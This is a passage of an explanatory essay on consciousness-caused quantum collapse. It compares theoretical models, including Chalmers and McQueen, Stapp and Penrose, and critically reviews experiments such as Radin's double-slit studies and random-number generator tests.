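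An experiment in 2016 came close to testing whether consciousness causes collapse. It used a quantum Fredkin gate, which swaps two qubits if a third is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Putting the third qubit in a superposition creates a superposition of swapping and not swapping the other two, and the results indicated that this superposition survived. But the two qubits didn't influence each other in both directions, so integrated information theory (IIT) probably assigns them no consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen suggest instead using two trapped ions, with laser pulses that exchange their states. They think it would be "foolhardy" to bet against quantum computers producing larger and larger superpositions.

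Even after a result like that, the general idea would be difficult to refute, because its supporters could say that consciousness requires a higher Φ, that collapse is slower, or that IIT is wrong. Each precise version can still be tested. Panpsychists, who think that even very simple things are conscious, have fewer such options. If every atom had experiences that caused rapid collapse, the sodium balls of more than 7,000 atoms described earlier could not have shown interference.

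### One measure of consciousness or many

Two other groups have proposed models based on integrated information. The table compares all three.

| Model | What drives collapse | What becomes definite |
|---|---|---|
| Kremnizer and Ranchin (2015) | A high amount of quantum integrated information | Positions |
| Okon and Sebastián | A superposition of different values of Φ | The value of Φ |
| Chalmers and McQueen | A superposition of different Q-shapes | The Q-shape |

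In Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin's model, systems with more integrated information are more likely to collapse to definite positions. Chalmers and McQueen object that this gives consciousness only a limited role, because what a person experiences makes no difference to the collapse.

Okon and Sebastián use a single quantity, Φ, though they allow it to stand for any physical property that matches consciousness perfectly. In their model a pointer can remain in a superposition until somebody looks at it, and then the superposition of experiences quickly disappears. The squared weight of the losing term shrinks roughly as

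exp[−2λt(Φ₁ − Φ₂)²]

so doubling the difference between the two values makes the collapse four times as fast. To explain why people don't notice these brief superpositions, they distinguish between having an experience and being able to notice or report it.

The physicist Adrian Kent defends using a single measure of consciousness in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*. The example of the green and blue screen works only if the two experiences have exactly the same Φ, which would require two brain states to be precisely symmetrical. Kent sees no reason to expect this in people or other animals. An artificial network could be perfectly symmetrical, but IIT assigns the same experience to networks with the same structure, so the experiences in the network's two states wouldn't differ as much as seeing green and seeing blue do.

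Kent's criticism seems right when two experiences have exactly equal Φ. But in a model like Okon and Sebastián's, a superposition of nearly equal values would also take a long time to collapse. If the Φ of seeing green and seeing blue differed by a thousandth as much as the Φ of being asleep and being awake, the collapse would take a million times longer. A single measure would therefore need a λ large enough to separate similar experiences quickly, but small enough that the Zeno effect doesn't keep people asleep.

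Okon and Sebastián identify a further difficulty. In standard quantum mechanics, a physical quantity has to correspond to one mathematical operator, like A in the collapse equation. There may be no such operator for "being a table", because tables can be made in so many ways. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that a brain made of silicon chips would be conscious if its parts interacted as neurons do. If consciousness can exist in such different materials, there may be no single operator for it either.

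### What happened before there were minds?

Bell's joke about the first single-celled creature points to a serious problem, which Roger Penrose also raised in 1989. Conscious life evolved through mutations, some of which presumably depended on quantum events. If only consciousness causes collapse, those mutations existed only as part of a superposition until they produced a conscious being.

Supporters can reply that unitary evolution doesn't need an observer. Over billions of years it would produce a superposition of histories, in some of which conscious creatures would evolve. Collapse could then leave only one history, along with its fossils and starlight. Geologists would find the same evidence as if each event had been definite when it happened. This account is consistent, but it implies that the universe had no single history for most of its past.

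The philosopher Barry Loewer raised a more precise problem in 2002. If the first collapse requires a universe that definitely contains consciousness, it never happens, because unitary evolution leads only to a superposition of universes with and without consciousness. If any such superposition is enough, the first collapse happens very early, when the part with a conscious creature has only a tiny weight. Chalmers and McQueen accept an early first collapse. They reply that nothing in the young universe may have met the conditions for consciousness, and that most of the first collapses would have led to a universe without consciousness. If the squared weight of the conscious part were one in a billion, collapse would remove that part in all but one in a billion cases. Under the strict law, these removals would continue forever, but if collapse takes time, the conscious part can grow again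 and eventually survive.

Other supporters suggest that a universal mind has existed since the universe began. But such a mind would have to avoid collapsing the superpositions of atoms and molecules, or they would never show interference.

The same reasoning applies to Carpenter and Anderson's experiment with the Geiger counter and the hammer. If the whole set-up stayed in a superposition until somebody became aware of the result, each term would still contain a record of when the hammer fell. The observers would find a consistent record either way, so the experiment can't refute the idea that consciousness causes collapse.

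### Stapp and the steering of the brain

The physicist Henry Stapp gave the mind a larger role than it has in Chalmers and McQueen's model, where consciousness always collapses the same kind of quantity. Stapp's observer chooses what to collapse by "asking a question of nature", such as whether the brain is in the state that leads to raising an arm. The answer is yes or no, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Stapp treats this questioning as a basic process in the observer's mind, separate from both unitary evolution and collapse.

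Stapp proposed that paying attention means asking the same question repeatedly. Once the answer is yes, rapid repetition would hold the brain in the corresponding state through the quantum Zeno effect, long enough for the arm to move. The mind would thus influence the brain without violating the Born rule for any single answer. But laser pulses slow an ion's transition by interacting with the ion, while Stapp's proposal requires the mind to slow change in the brain without any known interaction.

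Decoherence also makes it harder for the mind to hold a neuron in one state by repeatedly checking it. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing loses its interference in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, mainly because of collisions with nearby ions and water molecules. After that, the chance of a change grows in proportion to the time rather than to its square, so checking twice as often halves the chance at each check but leaves the total the same. To hold the neuron in one state, the mind would have to repeat its question within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while the processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

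Stapp replied that decoherence only turns the brain's state into a mixture of nearly classical alternatives, and that repeated questions could still hold each of these in place. But a nearly classical object, like a rolling ball, keeps moving even when it is observed frequently. The Zeno effect would hold it in place only if each question came before it had moved further than its tiny quantum spread, so Stapp's proposal would still require extremely rapid questioning.

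This objection doesn't affect Chalmers and McQueen's model. They assume that decoherence has already separated the brain's alternatives and that neurons work in the ordinary way. The only large-scale quantum process they need is the collapse that selects one alternative.

### Penrose's reversal

Penrose also connects collapse with consciousness, but in the theory he developed with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, gravity causes collapse, and collapse produces consciousness. The theory is called Orch OR, for "orchestrated objective reduction". Penrose argues that conscious understanding can't be reduced to an algorithm, so its physical basis must be a process that no computer could reproduce. He and Hameroff locate the collapses that produce consciousness in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside cells.

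This theory requires quantum superpositions to survive in the brain for much longer than Chalmers and McQueen's model does. Tegmark estimated that they would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated this in 2002 with different assumptions and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that the microtubules' surroundings could extend this further. French notes that the proposed mechanism has changed in response to criticism.

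In Penrose's theory, minds don't cause collapse, since the same gravitational process would occur in a stone. His theory and those in which only consciousness causes collapse therefore make different predictions for a perfectly isolated, unobserved dust grain in two places at once. For the grain in the earlier example, Penrose's formula gives the superposition a lifetime of about 0.02 seconds. If only consciousness causes collapse, the superposition would last until somebody looked.

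## Experiments with human observers

Since the 1970s, researchers have asked volunteers to look at quantum devices or to try to influence them by attention alone. The results bear on two separate claims: that awareness triggers collapse, and that a mind can influence which outcome occurs.

### Can one person tell whether another has looked?

In *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977), Hall, Kim and colleagues used two counters that displayed decays from the same radioactive source. One person chose whether to look at the first display. A second person watched the other display and tried to tell whether the first person had looked.

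The second person guessed correctly only half the time, and Hall and colleagues concluded that this cast doubt on the idea that an observer's mind causes collapse. Success would have meant that people can sense whether a quantum state has already collapsed. The first person could then have sent a message just by looking or not looking, and with entangled particles, such messages could have travelled faster than light.

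The second person's readings can't show whether the first person's look collapsed the state. If a click has a probability of 0.64, the second person finds one in about 64 per cent of runs, whether the state collapsed when the first person looked or the superposition lasted until the second person looked. Only a joint interference measurement on the source, both counters and everything they have interacted with could tell the two cases apart, and reading a display is not such a measurement.

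This is the reasoning behind no-signalling, and it applies to any theory in which awareness triggers collapse and the Born rule gives the probabilities. Such a theory predicts that people will guess at chance level, as do many-worlds and pilot-wave theory. The null result is evidence only against the further assumption that people can feel the difference between a superposition and a definite state.

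*Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function* (Bierman, 2003) made that assumption explicit and tested it differently. In the 1977 experiment, the signal reached the second display a few microseconds after the first, too soon for the first person to have become aware of it. Bierman lengthened the delay to one second. He also replaced the guesses with recordings of the second person's brain activity, because he thought a difference might appear in the first 300 milliseconds, before that person became conscious of the event.

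In Bierman's experiment, a Geiger counter detected particles from a weak source. In about half of the trials, chosen at random, a computer flashed a light to one person when a particle arrived. A second person, in the next room, always heard a beep one second after the particle arrived. If the second person's brain responded differently depending on whether the first person had seen a flash, that would suggest that brains react differently to uncollapsed signals. The Schrödinger equation predicts no such difference. Because the equation is linear, the brain responds to the beep in the "click" term exactly as it would to any other beep. Bierman offered no equation that predicts a difference either, so he had no prediction about which part of the response would differ, and he compared ten peaks.

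Three of the ten peaks, averaged over 30 people, differed at the 5 per cent level. If the peaks were independent, chance would produce three or more such differences only about 1.2 per cent of the time. However, all ten came from the same recordings, and two of the three were only 24 milliseconds apart. Bierman also ran a test that counts only how many people showed a difference in each direction. Two peaks pass it at the 5 per cent level, which would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Bierman's overall figure for this test, about 1 per cent, matches a threshold of 0.016, the p-value of the weaker of the two peaks. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

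Bierman wrote that strong claims need strong evidence and planned a follow-up with a non-quantum source for comparison. Whitmarsh and Bierman (2006), in *Consciousness and Quantum Physics*, report that the follow-up found no effect of earlier observation with either source.

### Radin's double-slit experiments

The best-known experiments are by Dean Radin at the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California. Participants try to weaken a laser's interference pattern by directing their attention at it. If this works, a camera will record a change that depends on what they are thinking, and someone who knows nothing about their thoughts could detect it. The change would be physical by the third question for telling conventions from facts, and participants could even use it to send Morse code.

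*Consciousness and the double-slit interference pattern* (Radin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) bases its prediction on two assumptions. The first, which is well established, is that interference fades when something records which slit the light used. The second is that attention might act as such a record. Theories in which awareness only triggers collapse don't include the second assumption, because no information about the slits travels from the sealed box to the participant's brain. *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data* (Tremblay, 2019) mentions a theory by R. Pradhan that allows such an effect by slightly changing the Born rule.

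The equipment was a 5-milliwatt laser, a metal foil with two slits 0.2 millimetres apart, and a camera with a single row of 3,000 pixels. In most sessions the participant sat about two metres away in a shielded steel room. A computer voice asked them alternately to influence the beam and to relax, for 40 periods of 15 to 30 seconds each. Participants could follow their progress on a graph or through a sound that changed with the pattern.

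The pattern consists of fine stripes, about 69 pixels apart, inside a broad band of light. The stripes come from interference between the two slits, while each slit alone would produce the broad band. A mathematical procedure called a Fourier transform measures the strength of each, on a logarithmic scale, and the team calculated

R = strength of the fine stripes / strength of the broad band

They predicted that R would fall during attention. To see how often chance would produce a given fall, they shifted each session's measurements in time by random amounts 5,000 times, recalculating the difference each time. In the table, z is the number of standard deviations from chance, and negative values agree with the prediction. The effect size is z divided by the square root of the number of sessions. The control sessions had no observers.

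| Experiment | Sessions | Effect size | z | z in control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | −0.26 | −1.56 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 31 | −0.25 | −1.39 | 0.44 to 0.91 |
| 3 | 33 | −0.13 | −0.72 | none |
| 4 | 22 | −0.13 | −0.59 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 50 | −0.63 | −4.48 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.17 | −1.21 | 1.43 |

With 29 extra sessions, the total was 250 sessions from 137 people, and the combined z was −4.36 (p = 6 × 10⁻⁶). Much of that result comes from experiment 5, the only one significant by itself. The other five experiments have a combined z of about −2.5.

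Experiment 5 was also the one in which attention and relaxation simply alternated. If R drifted upwards during a session, each attention period would score lower than the relaxation period after it. Radin and colleagues checked for this by removing the straight-line trend from each session, and the corrected and uncorrected scores had a correlation of 0.83. This is reassuring about individual sessions but doesn't rule out an effect of drift, since a drift that lowered every score by the same amount would still give a perfect correlation.

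Experiment 4 comes closest to testing whether awareness causes collapse. The equipment recorded interference patterns in April 2009 with nobody present. In June, 22 people watched these recordings for the first time while trying to lower R. The watched recordings gave a z of −0.59, and 22 unwatched ones gave −0.62. Radin and colleagues put more weight on the ten meditators, whose recordings gave −2.53. The other twelve people's recordings gave +1.74. Radin and colleagues had predicted that meditators would do better, but not that the others would score in the opposite direction.

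The team also looked for ordinary causes. Participants might have leaned towards the box while concentrating and warmed it, but thermometers showed no significant temperature difference between the two conditions. Later participants heard the instructions through headphones, so that sound from a loudspeaker couldn't shake the equipment.

In a second series, people took part over the internet from up to 18,000 kilometres away. *Psychophysical interactions with a double-slit interference pattern* (Radin, Michel and colleagues, 2013) reports an effect size of −0.09 for one of these experiments, with no sign that distance mattered. The 2,303 control sessions showed no effect. The participants' distance makes body heat an unlikely explanation, but an influence that doesn't weaken over 18,000 kilometres is also unlike any known physical force.

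### The commissioned replication

One of Radin's funders then commissioned a stricter test, described in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness* (Walleczek and von Stillfried, 2019). Radin collected the data without knowing which results belonged to which condition, and the team fixed the analysis in advance.

Each trial consisted of two 30-second periods. The participant concentrated and then relaxed, relaxed and then concentrated, concentrated in both periods, or relaxed in both. The team also ran an equal number of sham sessions, with the same sequences but nobody there. This made eight groups of 1,250 trials, or 10,000 in all.

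The prediction in the plan was that the light intensity would be lower during concentration, whichever period came first. Neither order produced a significant effect. But one group of sham trials showed a significant drop (z = −2.02, p = 0.021) where a real effect of concentration should have appeared. The intensity differed by about 0.016 per cent, roughly sixteen times the 0.001 per cent that Radin's group had estimated for the influence of consciousness.

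Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the equipment or the analysis has a hidden bias. They give a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, based on only two sham groups, one of which matched a prediction.

Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020), in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*, replied that eight comparisons give chance eight opportunities. If each has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is

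1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

After they corrected for this, none of the eight differences in average intensity was significant. They added that the planned computer script also compared how much the measurements varied, and that one of those comparisons stayed significant in a condition with people.

Walleczek and von Stillfried had argued that no correction was necessary, because each comparison used its own data and tested its own prediction. In *Response* (2020), they wrote that the reply from Radin's group "heavily misrepresented" their methods. They objected that Radin's group had asked for a correction only after seeing the results, and had presented an unplanned test as planned.

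Radin's group has the stronger argument about the sham result. Even with separate data for each comparison, at least one of eight would give a p-value of 0.021 or lower by chance about 16 per cent of the time. If we count only the two sham groups that could imitate the predicted effect, the figure is still about 4 per cent, so the result is weak evidence for a hidden bias. But the same standard applies to positive results of similar size, and the dispute doesn't affect the main finding. Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2021), in *Psychophysical Interactions with a Double-slit Interference Pattern*, agree that the planned analysis found no evidence of an effect. They report positive results from two new analyses of the same data, but say that future studies will have to show whether these are real.

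How much the null result counts against Radin's hypothesis depends on how large the effect is supposed to be. If the effect per session were as large as in 2012, it would probably have shown up in 250 sessions. An effect of 0.001 per cent would not, because the uncertainty for a group of 1,250 trials was about 0.0085 per cent.

### Reanalyses and later attempts

Radin's group published its most striking figure in 2016, from a two-year online experiment. The p-value was about 1 in 100 million. Tremblay reanalysed the data using the visibility of the stripes,

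visibility = (bright − dark) / (bright + dark)

so a pattern with a brightness of 80 at its brightest and 20 at its darkest has a visibility of 0.6.

Tremblay found an error in the statistics. To estimate the effect of chance, Radin's group repeatedly drew random samples from the sessions, but first threw out the most extreme sessions. The remaining sessions varied less than the full set, which made small shifts look far more significant than they were. Walleczek and von Stillfried pointed out that the first version of Tremblay's analysis contained the same error, and the journal announced the revised analysis in a *Correction* (2021).

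The result also depended on choices that were hard to justify. Tremblay tested 19 stripes with 26 possible delays between instruction and effect, a total of 494 tests. After correction for that number, the p-value for sessions with people was 0.1 in 2013 and 0.5 in 2014. For one stripe, the 2013 control sessions, which a computer ran without any people, showed a significant shift. The correction is cautious and could miss a weak effect. Using the nine-second delay that Radin's group took from an earlier experiment, and combining the two years as the group did, gives p-values as low as about 0.002. Tremblay thinks this might justify further replication but isn't strong evidence.

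Because of a programming mistake, the feedback in 2014 rewarded participants when the stripes became clearer instead of fainter, so Radin's group reversed the sign of that year's results before adding them to those of 2013. This makes sense if people can push the pattern in whichever direction they want. But if attention works by recording the path of the light, it should make the stripes fainter whatever the feedback. The 2014 results leaned slightly toward clearer stripes, so they can't support both ideas.

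In *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?*, Pallikari (2025) makes a different criticism of the 2012 experiments. The published interference pattern has a visibility of about 0.60, while the published Fourier spectrum implies only 0.16. Shifting the spectrum by one step makes the two agree, and Pallikari argues that such shifts during data processing created the whole effect. The mismatch does suggest a mistake, but the same shift in every period wouldn't produce a difference between attention and relaxation. Pallikari's reconstruction needs larger shifts during attention, and one published spectrum can't show that they occurred.

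Other researchers have tried to repeat the findings. The Brazilian physicist Gabriel Guerrer first tested 160 people to find the most promising analysis, then applied it to 80 more. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Gabriel Guerrer*, the second test did not give a significant result. In *Can the conscious observer affect the collapse of the wavefunction?*, Pinto reports three experiments, including one that sent entangled photons either to a camera or at the participant's head. None gave a reliably significant result, though one showed the predicted effect among participants who felt they could influence the pattern.

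Radin's group counts 28 experiments by several teams, 11 of which had statistically significant results. It calculates that chance alone would produce at least 11 significant results less than once in ten million times. That calculation assumes each experiment had only a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The risk is higher when researchers choose the analysis after seeing the data, or use a faulty test like the one Tremblay found.

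The newest experiment, Radin's *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (2025), has a better control. Radin sent custom-built devices to 47 people experienced in focusing their attention. Participants received feedback from one part of the interference pattern while the device recorded another part that nobody observed. The data as a whole supported none of the three hypotheses Radin had registered beforehand. In an analysis he hadn't planned, Radin found that interference gradually declined in the observed part compared with the unobserved one, with a p-value of about 6 in 100 trillion. This difference did not appear when participants weren't observing.

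In a summary on the Bial Foundation's website, *Psychophysical interactions in an optical diffraction system*, Radin writes that the results "partially supported" conscious collapse. That description is generous, because the experiment's registered predictions failed. The p-value is small enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the trend, even allowing for many unplanned analyses. But as the 2016 result showed, a small p-value doesn't rule out errors in the equipment or the analysis. Another laboratory could now register the trend in advance as a precise prediction and test it.

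### Random-number generators

A more direct test of steering uses a device that turns quantum events into a random string of 0s and 1s. If people could get more than 50 per cent 1s by wanting them, the Born rule would be wrong whenever somebody had a preference. Parapsychologists call this effect micro-psychokinesis. In *Collapse of the State Vector and Psychokinetic Effect*, Schmidt (1982) proposed a theory of it that modifies the collapse rule, combining Wigner's idea with reports of mental influence on quantum events. Chalmers and McQueen's main model predicts no such effect, because in it consciousness doesn't bias the outcome.

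In 2006 Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 such studies. They found a very small but statistically significant overall effect, which varied greatly between studies and was larger in the smaller ones. This is what we would expect if researchers tended to publish only their successes. A study with 1,000 random digits needs about 53.1 per cent 1s to reach significance, while one with a million needs only 50.1 per cent. If only significant studies appear in print, the small ones will seem to show a large effect even when there is none. Bösch and colleagues simulated this process and found that it could produce the whole pattern.

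Radin and three colleagues replied that selective publication was an implausible explanation, and that the analysis wrongly assumed the effect should be the same size however many digits a study used. The simulation does show only what publication bias could do, not what happened. A better test is to run studies whose results will be reported whatever they are. Three laboratories jointly repeated earlier random-number experiments in 2000 and didn't reproduce the effect.

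Markus Maier and colleagues in Munich have since registered their studies in advance and analysed them with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In an online study published in 2018, a quantum generator chose between pleasant and unpleasant pictures for 12,571 people. The data were about ten times more probable if the viewers had no influence on the choice than if they had some. Someone who had given influence a 50 per cent chance should then lower that to about 9 per cent.

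In 2024, Jakob, Dechamps and Maier of the same group also reported positive results, which they described as evidence for an unintentional influence connected with personality. Peter Bancel objected that they had made errors, including not adjusting for the number of tests, but they rejected his main criticisms. In 2025, Guerrer and colleagues presented four more registered experiments, in which people tried to influence distant generators while watching them by video. The experiments included 480 sessions, counting controls, and none met its criteria for success.

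### Have optics experiments already refuted conscious collapse?

In 2011 Shan Yu and Danko Nikolić argued that physicists don't need human volunteers to test whether consciousness causes collapse, because existing optics experiments have already refuted the idea. They reasoned that if only a conscious observer can cause collapse, photons should keep forming interference stripes until somebody learns which path they took. But in the delayed-choice quantum eraser, which uses entangled pairs of photons, the first photon of each pair helps form no stripes as long as its partner carries a record of the path, even if nobody looks at that record.

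José Acacio de Barros and Gary Oas replied in 2016 that the argument mistakes entanglement for collapse. The partner's record is enough to remove the stripes, as in any decoherence, and a collapse when somebody reads that record would not change the overall statistics. People who believe consciousness causes collapse and people who don't therefore expect the stripes to vanish at the same point.

This reply is correct, and the mistake it identifies is the one Hall and colleagues made. They expected conscious collapse to affect the second person's guesses, and Yu and Nikolić expected it to affect the first photon's pattern. Both experiments measure only part of an entangled system, and the statistics for that part are the same whether or not a collapse occurred.

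De Barros and Oas argued that, under reasonable assumptions about consciousness, no experiment could refute the hypothesis that consciousness causes collapse. Their conclusion is fair if consciousness occurs only in brains that nobody can isolate, but experimenters can test the predictions of a theory that assigns consciousness to a small quantum circuit.

### Triggering and steering

None of these experiments gives evidence for or against the claim that awareness triggers collapse without changing the probabilities. That claim predicts chance guesses in Hall's experiment, ordinary brain responses in Bierman's, unchanged stripes in Radin's, and equal numbers of 0s and 1s from a random-number generator. Theories without collapse predict the same null results. Only an experiment that tests for interference in a conscious system could give evidence either way.

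Steering does predict something different, and the better-controlled studies count against it. The commissioned double-slit experiment, Guerrer's tests, the tests of Radin's registered 2025 hypotheses and the largest of Maier's studies all failed to find the effects they were designed to detect. Positive results have come mainly from analyses that researchers chose afterwards, or from earlier studies whose results later ones didn't reproduce. An influence too small for these experiments to detect remains possible, but the experiments provide no good reason to believe in one.

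If another laboratory confirmed Radin's 2025 trend with a registered analysis and sham sessions, that would be evidence that attention can affect a physical device. It wouldn't show that attention does so by collapsing a quantum state. An unknown force that slightly moved the slits or warmed the laser could also blur the stripes, and physicists could describe that blurring entirely with the Schrödinger equation.
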